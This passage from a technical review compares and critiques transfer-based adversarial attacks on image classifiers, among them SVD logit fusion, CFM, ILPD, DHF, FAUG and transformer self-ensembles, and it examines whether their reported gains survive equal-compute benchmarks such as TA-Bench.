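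For ResNet-152, the description of the main experiments places the chosen layer in the fourth stage, although the third did best in the layer comparison. That comparison judged layers by attack success on the target networks, so an attacker with a new surrogate would need other networks to find the best layer.

In Weng and colleagues' formula, $\beta$ is the weight of the original logits. Raising it gives the top-1 component less influence, and at $\beta = 1$ the attack is the ordinary one without fusion. The best value was about 0.5 on all five targets. Weng and colleagues write that success falls when $\beta$ rises above 0.5 and take this to mean that the top-1 component alone is insufficient, but that explanation doesn't fit their formula.

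The fall above $\beta = 0.5$ therefore shows that the original logits work better when fused with those of the top-1 component. The poor result at $\beta = 0$, where the attack uses only that component, is what shows that the component is insufficient by itself. Weng and colleagues describe the two end points correctly elsewhere in the same passage. The mistake doesn't affect the main results, which use $\beta = 0.5$, where both weights are equal.

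They also tried keeping the $k$ strongest components in the second branch instead of one. A single component clearly improved on the ordinary attack, but the benefit declined when $k$ exceeded 2 and levelled off from about $k = 5$. With more components, $Z$ approaches $X$, so both branches compute nearly the same logits. The early levelling-off suggests that the surrogate's output depends mostly on a few of the 289 components.

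### Representation similarity

To explain the gains, Weng and colleagues compared features using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similarly two sets of features arrange the same images. Let $F$ and $G$ be two matrices with one row per image and one column per feature, after subtracting each column's mean. Linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(F, G) = \frac{\|G^{\top}F\|_F^2}{\|F^{\top}F\|_F \, \|G^{\top}G\|_F}$$

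where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The formula looks abstract, but it has a simple equivalent. The matrix $FF^{\top}$ lists the dot product of every pair of images in the first feature space, and $GG^{\top}$ does the same in the second. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables. It is 1 if the two spaces differ only by a rotation and an overall scale, so it can compare networks that use different coordinates or different numbers of features.

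The first comparison is between clean and adversarial images on the surrogate, Inception v3. A lower value means the attack changed the features more.

| Layer, from early to late | Without fusion | With fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Early convolution | 0.928 | 0.925 |
| Last block at 35 by 35 positions | 0.718 | 0.690 |
| Last block at 17 by 17 positions (the attacked layer) | 0.614 | 0.470 |
| Last convolutional block | 0.277 | 0.212 |
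| Pooled features | 0.128 | 0.114 |
| Logits | 0.089 | 0.073 |

The drop is by far the largest at the layer where the attack extracts the top-1 component, which confirms that fusion changes how that layer represents the images. However, these are white-box measurements, and feature attacks such as FDA also disrupt the surrogate but don't always transfer well.

Weng and colleagues also compared networks by measuring the CKA between Inception v3's features and a target's features for the same adversarial images. With ResNet-152 as the target, fusion raised the CKA from 0.207 to 0.227 in the pooled features and from 0.218 to 0.245 in the logits. With VGG-16, it raised the CKA from 0.111 to 0.117 in the pooled features and from 0.179 to 0.190 in the logits.

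Weng and colleagues argue that transfer improves because the two networks represent the new adversarial images more similarly. The changes in CKA fit that account, but they are small, between 0.006 and 0.027, and have no error estimates. Higher CKA also doesn't necessarily mean better transfer, since CKA was highest on clean images (0.441 in the logits for ResNet-152), which aren't meant to fool either network.

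### The comparison with FIA and NAA

Weng and colleagues report that their attack outperforms FIA and NAA and takes much less time. The table gives their success rates (in per cent) with Inception v3 as the surrogate. The last column comes from their main experiment, which used plain MI-FGSM as the back-end.

| Target | FIA | NAA | Fusion, as compared with FIA and NAA | Fusion with MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
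| Inception v4 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 55.2 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 79.1 | 82.4 | 85.2 | 52.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 80.7 | 44.9 |
| Time for 1,000 images | 7,081 s | 7,163 s | 1,029 s | 30 s |

In this comparison, the fused attack's success rate is about 30 points higher than with MI-FGSM, and the attack takes 34 times as long, so it must use a much stronger back-end. Weng and colleagues write that they used the same settings and augmentation as in the NAA experiments. But their FIA and NAA figures are identical to those in the NAA paper, whose FIA results are close to those the original FIA paper reports for these targets without augmentation.

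The comparison is thus probably between an augmented attack and two unaugmented ones. In FIA's own tests with this surrogate, augmentation raised its average by 8.4 points, which is more than the fused attack's lead over FIA on two of the three targets in the table. Weng and colleagues don't report how the same strong back-end performs without fusion, so the comparison can't show how much fusion contributed.

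The fused attack doesn't always lead. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, NAA did slightly better on Inception v4 (85.9% against 84.8%) and Inception-ResNet v2 (83.6% against 83.1%). With Inception-ResNet v2 as the surrogate, the fused attack was well ahead, with 92.2% against 78.0% on Inception v4.

The times are also hard to interpret. FIA's 30 extra gradient passes bring its total to four times that of MI-FGSM. At the speed Weng and colleagues measured for MI-FGSM, FIA should take about 94 seconds, not 7,081. Either the implementations differ greatly in efficiency, or the timed versions of FIA and NAA processed many extra copies of each image. The extra passes do slow FIA down, but probably by less than these measurements suggest.

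### Extra computation and missing controls

Comparing the same back-end with and without fusion gives a more reliable measure of the added running time. On Inception v3, fusion increased the running time of eleven back-ends by 22% to 31%, close to the 25% to 30% that Weng and colleagues state. With MI-FGSM, for example, attacking 1,000 images took 30.0 seconds with fusion and 23.4 without. The increase is moderate because both branches share the layers before the decomposition.

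None of the baselines had this extra time. With it, VT-MI-FGSM could have sampled about 26 nearby points per step instead of 20, and SI-NI-FGSM could have used a sixth copy of the image. Such changes might produce part of the gain, although some back-ends might not benefit from more computation. Running the baseline for more iterations wouldn't always be a fair test, because extra iterations can reduce transfer.

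The choice of back-end matters more than fusion in these experiments. On Inception v3, SI-NI-FGSM without fusion reached 72.2% in 110 seconds, while S²I-FGSM with fusion reached 63.4% in 891 seconds. Fusion is still useful to an attacker with little computing time, because adding it to MI-FGSM gains 4.5 points for less than seven extra seconds.

Another missing control is a second branch that alters the features in some other way, such as randomly deleting channels or blurring the feature maps. Like the SVD branch, it would give the attack a second version of the surrogate, and attacks that use several versions usually transfer better than attacks that use one. The tests with different $k$ show that keeping one component works better than keeping five, but they don't compare the SVD with a simpler alteration of similar strength.

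The range of networks is narrow too. All the surrogates and standard targets in the success-rate tests belong to the Inception and ResNet families. VGG-16 appears only in the CKA measurements and attention maps, and there are no transformers. The attack is also absent from the untargeted tests in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, where many of these problems would have been easier to resolve.

The journal version, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Logits Mixup With Dominant Decomposed Feature* (2024), doesn't appear to close these gaps. Its abstract describes the same attack and again claims better transfer to "normally trained CNNs" and defences, but doesn't mention transformers or baselines given equal computation.

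### Adding a sparse component and more layers

Pu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank and Sparsity Are All You Need*, extend the idea to several layers and to transformers. They criticise the SVD attack for relying on one layer and one gradient path, which ignores how features differ between shallow and deep layers. Their method, LRS-Attack, splits features into a low-rank part with a few SVD-like components and a sparse part with a few large entries. The low-rank part is meant to capture the image's overall content and the sparse part its local details.

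A small example shows what the sparse part adds. Suppose that two channels have a value of 2 everywhere except for one spike of 8. The SVD's top-1 component and the split into low-rank and sparse parts are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 8 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.8 & 2.7 \\ 2.4 & 2.4 & 7.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

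The spike in the second channel also distorts the first channel in the top-1 component. The split puts the spike in the sparse part and leaves the common pattern intact.

LRS-Attack finds the two parts by alternating between them. With the low-rank part fixed, it subtracts that part from the features and keeps only the large entries of what remains, which is called hard thresholding. With the sparse part fixed, it fits a low-rank matrix to the rest. In the example, if the procedure starts with a low-rank part of zero and keeps one entry, it first puts the whole 8 in the sparse part. The low-rank fit then gives 0.97 at that position, so the sparse entry becomes 7.03. The next fit gives 1.40, and further rounds bring the low-rank value toward 2 and the sparse entry toward 6.

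Computing a full SVD in each round would be slow, so Pu and colleagues write the low-rank part as a product $AB^{\top}$ of two narrow matrices and update $A$ and $B$ in turn, with a penalty that keeps their entries small. They start the solver from an existing approximation (a warm start), so it needs fewer updates to reach a good one.

The attack uses the sparse part in shallow layers, both parts in middle layers and the low-rank part in deep layers, and fuses the resulting logits. This fits the usual view that shallow layers respond to local patterns and deep layers to whole objects. The attack also extends the range of usable layers, since Weng and colleagues found that their low-rank component worked poorly in shallow ones.

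Pu and colleagues used three CNNs (Inception v3, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and three transformers (ViT-B, DeiT-B and CaiT-S) as surrogates. They report that LRS-Attack consistently transfers better than earlier attacks across CNNs, transformers and defended models. This test is much broader than the 2023 one and suggests that fusing logits from simplified features is also useful for surrogates other than Inception and ResNet.

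Computation matters even more here than in the original attack. A branch that starts at a shallow layer has to run nearly the whole network again, which takes almost as much computation as attacking another surrogate. Pu and colleagues examine the trade-off between running time and success. The most informative baseline would be an ordinary logit attack that uses the same number of forward and backward passes on augmented copies of the image.

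### A defence built on singular components

If adversarial examples damage particular components of the features, a defence could try to repair or suppress those components. Weng and colleagues suggest preserving the singular vectors that correspond to the largest singular value of a clean image's features. A defence receives only the altered image, so it can't copy these vectors and would have to estimate the clean features.

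In *Defending Against Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks Using SVD-Driven Feature Evolution*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose a module that can be added to an existing classifier. It uses the SVD to split the input into features associated with different singular values and joins them along the channel dimension. It then reconstructs representations at several levels and adjusts their weights according to the other channels, which is meant to suppress the features that contribute most to the attack. They report state-of-the-art robustness against several types of transfer attack.

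Adjustable weights make sense because always removing the strongest component would also remove much of the evidence for the correct class. In the two-channel example, removing it would discard 90% of the features' squared size.

An attacker who knows about such a module would be a harder test for it. That attacker could add a similar module to the surrogate, backpropagate through both and make adversarial examples that survive the reweighting. The attack wouldn't need access to the defended network's weights, so it would still be a transfer attack.

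## Other attacks that alter features on the way to the logits

The top-1 fusion attack changes a layer's features but still computes its loss at the logits. Several other attacks do the same with only one pass through the later layers instead of two. Let $h(x')$ be the current image's features at some layer and $g$ the rest of the surrogate. These attacks alter the features with an operation $A$ and optimise

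$$J\big(g(A(h(x'))),\, y\big)$$

The alteration happens only inside the attacker's surrogate.

These attacks rely on $g$ being nonlinear. If $g$ were linear and the loss were a single logit, adding noise to the features would leave the gradient unchanged. Shrinking the feature change by a constant factor would alter only the gradient's length, which doesn't affect a sign step. In a real network, altered features turn some units on or off and change the class probabilities, so the gradient points in a different direction.

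### Mixing in the features of clean images

Clean feature mixup (CFM) is a targeted attack that Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, designed around the idea of competition. They wanted the perturbation to succeed even while other perturbations pushed the image towards other classes or back towards the true one. Optimising those competitors would require extra backward passes, so CFM imitates them with stored features:

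1. Run a batch of clean images through the surrogate once, and store the outputs of the deeper convolutional layers and all fully connected layers.
2. At each iteration of the attack, let each of these layers mix its features with probability 0.1.
3. In a layer that mixes, pair each image with the stored features of a random image from the batch, possibly itself.
4. Replace each channel $f_c$ with $(1-\alpha_c) f_c + \alpha_c f_c^{\text{clean}}$, where $\alpha_c$ is a random number between 0 and 0.75.
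5. Compute the logit loss, backpropagate it to the pixels and take a step.

An image's own clean features pull the prediction back towards the true class, and another image's features pull it towards that image's class.

The only fully connected layer in ResNet-50 computes the logits. Mixing at that layer scales the chosen class's gradient without changing its direction, so it has no effect on an attack that uses the logit loss. The benefit must therefore come from mixing at the convolutional layers.

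The table gives average targeted success rates (in per cent) on nine CNNs other than the surrogate. All attacks use the logit loss, momentum and TIM, with a budget of 16/255 and 300 iterations. RDI is a version of DIM that shrinks the enlarged image to its original size, Admix blends small amounts of other images into the pixels, and ODI renders the image onto 3D objects.

| Attack | ResNet-50 surrogate | Inception v3 surrogate | Seconds per image (ResNet-50) |
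|---|---|---|---|
| RDI | 44.0 | 4.9 | 3.29 |
| RDI with Admix | 53.5 | 9.2 | 9.73 |
| ODI | 66.0 | 21.7 | 9.05 |
| RDI with CFM | 72.0 | 32.9 | 3.72 |

CFM adds 28 points to RDI on both surrogates and takes 13% longer. Mixing features also works much better than Admix's mixing of pixels, which takes nearly three times as long as RDI alone.

Byun and colleagues removed parts of CFM one at a time, using a ResNet-50 trained on very small adversarial perturbations as the surrogate and ten harder targets, half of them transformers. RDI alone succeeded 41.0% of the time and full CFM 61.9%. Mixing in only the image's own clean features raised success to 55.7%, about 70% of full CFM's gain over RDI. Using one mixing ratio for all channels lowered success by less than a percentage point. When CFM mixed in the features of other images under attack instead of clean ones, success was 59.2%, so using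 clean features helps only a little.

The attack tolerated moderate changes to its settings, but its success rate fell to 50.3% when layers mixed with probability 0.15 and mixing ratios of up to 1. Byun and colleagues tested these settings on the target networks, which a real attacker couldn't do.

### Shrinking the perturbation at a middle layer

Intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD) is the single-stage attack that Li and colleagues proposed as an alternative to ILA. They had compared the two stages of ILA on a pair of VGG-19 networks with identical early layers. ILA's final feature change had a cosine of about 0.90 with its guide, yet it raised the target's loss less than smaller changes exactly along the guide. ILPD therefore looks for a direction that already works at a reduced size:

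$$\max_{x'} \; J\Big(g\big(h(x) + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}(h(x') - h(x))\big),\, y\Big)$$

With $\gamma = 10$, the later layers receive the clean features plus a tenth of the change. If that tenth is enough to mislead the surrogate, the full change should leave a margin for differences between networks. This isn't guaranteed, because a nonlinear network may respond differently to the larger change.

Li and colleagues also explain ILPD in terms of gradient similarity. Over the course of an I-FGSM attack, the surrogate's gradient becomes less and less like the target's. To find out where the two diverge, Li and colleagues used ten pairs of VGG-19 networks. Transfer improved markedly when they gave the surrogate either the target's pattern of active units in the later layers or the target's loss gradient at the logits. The logit gradient mattered more in early iterations, and the active units mattered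 slightly more at the end.

An attacker can't make these replacements. But an adversarial example usually misleads the target less than the surrogate, so shrinking the feature change should bring the surrogate's state closer to the target's. With ILPD, the gradients were better aligned after about the first 20 iterations, and the success rate after 100 iterations was 4 points higher than with I-FGSM.

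The gain was much larger on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 8/255, I-FGSM averaged 22.4% on thirteen targets, ILA++ 47.0% and ILPD 57.1%. The choice of layer mattered little. Even at the first layer of ResNet-50, ILPD reached 53.1%, keeping nearly nine tenths of its gain over I-FGSM. The network does so little processing before that point that mixing features there is close to mixing the images. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on attacking a middle layer.

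Some of ILPD's benefit may come from noise. ILA++ and NAA randomly change the clean image, so Li and colleagues added noise to it in ILPD, with a standard deviation of 0.05 (about 13/255). The noisy clean features have a weight of $1 - 1/\gamma$, so setting $\gamma = 1$ removes both the noise and the decay. They found that every $\gamma$ above 1 improved on $\gamma = 1$, but if these tests used the same noise, they don't separate its effect from that of the decay.

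The noise also requires the attack to run the clean image through the first part of the surrogate at every iteration, but this adds fairly little computation because it needs no extra backward pass.

### Random changes to many layers or just one

*Diversifying the High-level Features for better Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes DHF, an attack based on the redundancy of large networks. ResNet-101 still classified 60.0% of images correctly with a random half of the activations in the last sixth of its layers masked. In each layer it affects, DHF mixes in the image's own clean features with a random weight of up to 0.2, then replaces a random 10% of the activations with the mean activation.

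On average over nine models and three surrogates (ResNet-101, ResNet-152 and Inception-ResNet v2), DHF raised the success rate of MI-FGSM from 45.2% to 61.1%. Ghost networks, an earlier method that applies dropout or random scaling throughout the surrogate, reached 57.7%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues say the methods require the same amount of computation, although DHF has to compute the clean features at least once and keep them in memory.

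Most of the attack's transferability seems to come from the mixing. Transfer was low without it. Replacing 10% of activations with the mean helped only slightly, and replacing more hurt. The attack worked best when it altered the last five-sixths of the layers, so the "high-level features" in the title come from most of the network's layers.

FAUG, described in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), is simpler still. At each iteration, it adds new normally distributed noise to one layer, with a mean of zero and, for ResNet-50, a standard deviation of 0.3. The attack needs no clean features, and adding the noise takes almost no time.

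Averaged over eight surrogates, FAUG raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 52.4% to 60.0%. The 26.22-point gain reported in the abstract is over TIM on DenseNet-121. On that surrogate, FAUG improved on its own back-end, MI-FGSM, by 9.8 points. With four stronger back-ends, the average gain was only 2.0 points, perhaps because most of them already average gradients over several versions of the image. FAUG added 5.8 to 11.6 points to attacks that fuse the logits of four surrogates.

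The type of noise mattered less than where the attack added it. On ResNet-50, the success rate was 61.9% with normal noise, 61.2% with uniform noise and 56.2% with dropout. Adding the noise to the pooling layer near the start of the network lowered it to 46.6%, 9 points below plain MI-FGSM. On Visformer, success ranged from 37.0% to 74.2% depending on the layer, compared with 63.8% for MI-FGSM. Wang, Yao and colleagues used one noise level for all layers in this comparison. Because the size of the activations can vary between layers, some layers may have done badly because the noise was too strong for them.

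In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, DHF and FAUG have average success rates of 45.2% and 45.4% on the twelve models other than the surrogate. MI-FGSM averages 33.1% alone and 45.6% with DIM, so randomly altering features helps about as much as randomly resizing the image.

### Predictions from every block of a vision transformer

A vision transformer passes its patch vectors through a stack of blocks. Many models add one more vector, the class token, which collects information from the patches, and the final classifier reads only this token. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, noticed that every block outputs a class token that the same classifier could read. If $f_1, \dots, f_n$ are the blocks and $g$ is now the final classifier, block $k$ gives the prediction

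$$F_k(x) = g\big(f_k(\cdots f_2(f_1(x)))\big)$$

The self-ensemble attack maximises the loss of all $n$ predictions together. It needs only one pass through the blocks, since each prediction reuses the blocks before it.

Training aligns the classifier only with the last block's token, so it works poorly on tokens from early blocks. When Naseer and colleagues applied the classifier to tokens from the first six blocks of DeiT, a family of vision transformers, accuracy was almost zero.

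This is a particular problem for an untargeted attack that adds up the blocks' cross-entropy losses. As with losses averaged over several surrogates, the gradient at the logits is largest for the predictions that give the true class the lowest probability, and here those come from the blocks that classify worst. For a block that guesses among 1,000 classes, the gradient at the true class's logit has a magnitude of about 0.999 from the start, compared with 0.05 for a last block that gives the true class a probability of 0.95.

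Naseer and colleagues added a token-refinement module between each block and the shared classifier. The module arranges the patch vectors in a 14 by 14 grid, runs a small convolutional network over them, and averages the result into one vector. It also passes the class token through a small fully connected network and merges the output with the averaged patch vector. Training these modules made the intermediate predictions considerably more accurate.

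With ordinary MI-FGSM, adversarial examples from DeiT-B transferred less well to ResNet-152 and a large ViT than those from DeiT-T, which has about one-seventeenth as many parameters. Examples made with the self-ensemble, with or without refinement, transferred much better. Naseer and colleagues conclude that examples from large transformers transfer poorly because of the attack, not because of the features the models learn.

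*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) objects that many transformers have too few class tokens for the method, and that refinement is slow and needs the ImageNet training set. Naseer and colleagues suggest using the average of the patch vectors where there is no class token, which at least partly answers the first objection. The need for the training set matters for an attacker who has a trained model but not its data.

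### Why altered surrogates help

The usual explanation for these attacks, as for input augmentation, is that a perturbation that has to work on many versions of the surrogate can't depend much on the peculiarities of any one version.

For example, suppose that the chosen class's logit is $\max(h_1, h_2)$ and a targeted attack has raised the features from their clean values of (1, 2) to (3, 2.5). The gradient now goes only to $h_1$, so the attack keeps raising that feature, even though the target model might rely on $h_2$. The table shows what the later layers would receive under each attack.

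| Attack | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Feature that receives the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 3 | 2.5 | $h_1$ |
| CFM with the image's own features, ratios 0.5 and 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.45 | $h_2$ |
| CFM with the image's own features, ratios 0.1 and 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.25 | $h_1$ |
| ILPD, $\gamma = 10$ | 1.2 | 2.05 | $h_2$ |
| DHF, mixing with a weight of 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | $h_1$ |
| FAUG, noise of −0.4 and 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | $h_2$ |

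CFM alternates between the two features, so the attack ends up using both. FAUG's noise also reverses their order about 12% of the time at a standard deviation of 0.3. DHF's mixing is too weak to reverse it here, but replacing $h_1$ with the mean of the two features would send some gradient to each.

ILPD instead uses a fixed mixing ratio and moves the features back towards their clean values, where $h_2$ matters more. Mixing in clean features may therefore help in two ways, by varying the surrogate and by keeping the gradient close to its value at the clean image. FAUG's gains show that variety can be enough, since its noise does not pull features towards their clean values. CFM's ablation also supports variety as the explanation, because features from other images under attack worked nearly as well as clean ones. ILPD may benefit more from staying near the clean image, but the noise in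 its experiments makes this hard to judge.

### Features and logits in targeted attacks

Feature-space fine-tuning (FFT) computes its loss at a middle layer. It starts from an existing targeted adversarial example, strengthens the features that support the target class and weakens those that support the original class.

Wang and colleagues compared FFT and CFM with attacks on the logits, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They conclude that manipulating intermediate features consistently gives better targeted transfer than manipulating the logits, because different architectures share more of the information in intermediate features. The table gives their success rates in per cent. BFA is a later variant of FIA. The fifth column excludes the surrogate and the defences.

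| Attack | Loss computed at | Published average, 13 models | Surrogate | Seven other standard models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFM | Logits | 37.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 |
| Logit loss | Logits | 14.8 | 57.2 | 14.6 |
| Logit margin | Logits | 14.5 | 56.5 | 14.4 |
| FFT | Middle layer | 13.3 | 97.3 | 9.2 |
| Po+Trip | Logits | 11.6 | 100.0 | 6.4 |
| BFA | Middle layer | 4.3 | 24.8 | 3.7 |
| ILPD | Logits | 1.6 | 14.2 | 0.8 |

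The results support the conclusion for CFM but not for FFT. FFT's published average is below that of both logit attacks, and more than half of it comes from its score on the surrogate. FFT did worse than the logit loss on all seven other standard models. Po+Trip also scored below the logit loss. Wang and colleagues count it among the methods that manipulate intermediate features, but they describe its loss as measuring distances between logits and labels.

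In its original form, CFM also uses the logit loss, and it changes only the features used to compute the logits. Its success shows that a logit attack can transfer much better when the surrogate's features vary during the attack, but it doesn't show that a loss on intermediate features is better than one on the logits.

CFM's lead in this benchmark may also depend on augmentation, because the benchmark's default back-end has none, while CFM normally runs with RDI. In Byun and colleagues' tests on the ten harder targets, with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the logit loss succeeded 0.6% of the time alone, 9.3% with CFM, 17.5% with RDI and 42.8% with both. If the benchmark used RDI for CFM but not for the logit loss, some of CFM's 33-point lead on the seven standard models would come from RDI. CFM gained 28 points in Byun and colleagues' comparison, which is more reliable because it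 used the same loss and augmentation on both sides.

ILPD's poor result fits its design, which Li and colleagues developed and tested for untargeted attacks. Like CFM, ILPD mixes in clean features, but with $\gamma = 10$ the later layers receive 90% clean features at every iteration, while CFM leaves most layers unaltered. This makes the surrogate unlikely to predict a particular wrong class, and ILPD fooled it only 14.2% of the time.

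The benchmark may also understate how well FFT works. Fine-tuning depends on the example it starts from, and the published results don't include success rates before fine-tuning. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024) describe feature-space fine-tuning as an efficient way to improve existing targeted examples. They found that the fine-tuning path tends to circle the edge of a flat region of the loss, and report that averaging the points along the path gives better transfer than using only the last one.

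*Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (2024) extends the idea behind CFM. Its method combines clean features with feature perturbations learned during the attack, and updates these perturbations at random with momentum to limit the extra computation.

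## Whether the reported gains survive equal testing

A new attack can look better than it is if researchers compare it with a weak baseline. Many papers on feature attacks use only I-FGSM or MI-FGSM as the back-end, although input augmentation makes both much stronger. In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues ran the same attacks with plain I-FGSM and with a strong back-end that uses several augmentations. With the strong back-end, most of the feature attacks' advantage disappeared.

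### Feature losses on a strong back-end

The strong back-end applies all its augmentations to a single copy of the image at each iteration, so it needs no more gradient passes than I-FGSM. The table gives the target models' mean percentage accuracy, averaged over ten surrogates, so lower values indicate a stronger attack. Li and colleagues tuned the attacks without using the 15 new targets.

| Attack | I-FGSM, 8/255 | Strong back-end, 8/255 | Strong back-end, 8/255, 15 new targets | I-FGSM, 16/255 | Strong back-end, 16/255 |
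|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-end alone | 91.58 | 42.42 | 52.65 | 83.71 | 22.73 |
| TAP | 91.25 | 51.54 | 62.13 | 80.46 | 25.85 |
| FIA | 80.07 | 54.14 | 62.92 | 64.15 | 36.55 |
| ILA++ | 79.85 | 41.50 | 52.96 | 63.32 | 18.54 |
| NAA | 72.65 | 42.60 | 53.48 | 44.67 | 22.93 |

With I-FGSM at 8/255, NAA lowers accuracy by 18.9 points and FIA lowers it by 11.5. On the strong back-end, which augments the input, NAA makes almost no difference on average, and FIA weakens the attack, raising accuracy by 11.7 points. Switching from I-FGSM to this back-end without a feature loss lowers accuracy by 49.2 points, far more than any feature loss does on I-FGSM.

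The likely reason is that the two techniques overlap. FIA and NAA average gradients over masked or darkened copies of the image to remove what is specific to the surrogate, and augmentation removes much of it too. FIA also fixes its weights before the attack starts, whereas cross-entropy on an augmented image gives a new direction at every step. This difference could explain why FIA does harm, but the benchmark doesn't test that.

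The best layer for FIA also changed, moving from the first half of the network to the last stage or block in seven of the ten surrogates. In ResNet-50, only average pooling and one linear layer follow the last stage, so FIA's weighted sum of features there is the true class's logit, up to a constant. With that surrogate, the best version of FIA on the strong back-end is therefore a logit attack, and it does slightly worse than cross-entropy, leaving accuracy at 38.22% rather than 35.70%.

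FIA's average loss comes mostly from newer surrogates. It changes accuracy by −0.2 to +4.1 points on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception v3, which resemble the networks in FIA's original tests, but raises it by 24.0 points on EfficientNetV2-M and 17.6 on ConvNeXt-B. NAA's effect also varies somewhat by surrogate. It helps by 4.0 points on Inception v3 and hurts by 2.3 on ResNet-50.

TAP may have been at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues kept its published settings but chose a new layer for FIA, NAA, ILA and ILA++ on each surrogate and back-end.

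Some feature-level gains survive equal testing. With the strong back-end at 16/255, ILA++ lowers accuracy from 22.73% to 18.54%, and the simpler ILA lowers it to 17.69%. Both attacks start from an adversarial example the back-end has already made, so they can build on augmentation instead of replacing it. But the gain depends on the perturbation budget. At 8/255, ILA++ lowers accuracy by 0.9 points on the original targets and raises it by 0.3 on the new ones. When Li and colleagues instead limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 5, ILA raised accuracy from 55.46% to 59.67%.

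The strong back-end also beat attacks that train an image generator. The best of these was GAPF, whose generator learns to move a classifier's features away from their clean values. With a ResNet-152 surrogate, target accuracy was 52.91% under GAPF and 31.14% under the strong back-end.

### Gains that grow or vanish with the back-end

A weak back-end can hide a real improvement as well as exaggerate a small one. The self-ensemble attack, which reads a prediction from every block of a transformer, lowered accuracy only from 90.28% to 89.18% when Li and colleagues ran it with I-FGSM on DeiT-B. On the strong back-end, it lowered accuracy from 36.58% to 18.61%. It was unreliable across surrogates, though, and slightly weakened the attack on ViT-B.

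Better surrogates also gave mixed results. Using an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate lowered accuracy under I-FGSM from 87.79% to 47.49%, consistent with the "little robustness" findings of Zhang and colleagues. On the strong back-end, the ordinary ResNet-50 was the better surrogate at 8/255 (35.70% accuracy against 43.00%), but the adversarially trained one was better at 16/255 (9.67% against 15.30%). So augmentation could also provide part of the adversarially trained model's advantage at the smaller budget.

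Fine-tuning the surrogate to approximate a distribution over networks (MBA in the newer benchmark) held up better. It lowered accuracy on the strong back-end from 35.70% to 27.09% on the original targets and from 52.38% to 47.13% on the new ones.

### Equal numbers of gradient passes

Some attacks improve transfer by computing many gradients at each iteration. Li and colleagues tested whether three of them do better than a simple average of the same number of gradients:

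- Variance tuning (VT) adds random noise to the image and runs 20 backward passes per iteration.
- The interaction-reduced attack (IR) penalises interactions between parts of the perturbation and randomly drops patches of it.
- TAIG follows integrated gradients, which it computes from scaled and noisy copies of the image.

Each baseline used the same augmentation and the same number of backward passes per iteration as the attack it was compared with, but only averaged the gradients. All three baselines transferred better than the attacks, under both a per-pixel limit and a Euclidean limit on the perturbation. Li and colleagues conclude that augmentation and averaging, rather than the mechanisms the inventors proposed, may account for most of these methods' gains.

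For VT, the formula itself points to this conclusion. VT defines the "variance" $V$ as the average gradient near the image minus the gradient at the image, and adds it to the ordinary gradient. As Wang and colleagues write the update, both terms belong to the same point, so

$$\nabla J(x_t) + V(x_t) = \nabla J(x_t) + \Big(\overline{\nabla J}(x_t) - \nabla J(x_t)\Big) = \overline{\nabla J}(x_t)$$

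where $\overline{\nabla J}$ is the average over noisy copies. The ordinary gradient cancels, and what remains is the baseline. In versions that reuse the variance from the previous step, the cancellation is only approximate, and the baseline has the advantage of using current gradients.

Counting gradient passes is fairer than counting iterations, but it leaves out other computation, such as running an SVD or a second network. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) argue for comparing transfer attacks at equal running time. Attackers want the highest success rate they can get in the time available, and a faster attack can run more iterations in that time. In their tests, some attacks reached higher success rates with the extra iterations.

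TA-Bench doesn't include the top-1 fusion attack of Weng and colleagues. In their own tests, the attack improved on several heavily augmented back-ends, but those baselines didn't get equal running time, so it's unclear whether the gains would hold if they did.

### The newer ranking of feature attacks

Wang and colleagues compared many more feature attacks, including several newer than TA-Bench. The table gives untargeted success rates in per cent with a ResNet-50 surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and ten iterations. RPA is a variant of FIA that masks patches of various sizes, and DANAA is a variant of NAA that follows a curved rather than a straight path.

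| Attack | Published average, 13 models | Average without surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| ILA++ | 36.8 | 28.4 |
| ILA | 37.7 | 34.5 |
| FIA | 38.6 | 36.2 |
| NAA | 40.5 | 36.9 |
| DANAA | 56.6 | 51.6 |
| RPA | 59.5 | 57.3 |
| ILPD | 63.3 | 59.6 |
| P2FA | 69.3 | 66.8 |
| BFA | 71.6 | 68.9 |

The last column averages the results on the individual models, and these averages don't always match the published ones. For example, FIA's individual results average 41.0% with the surrogate included, but its published average is 38.6%. The order of attacks that are a few points apart is therefore unreliable, but the gap between the older attacks and the best newer ones is much too large for this to matter.

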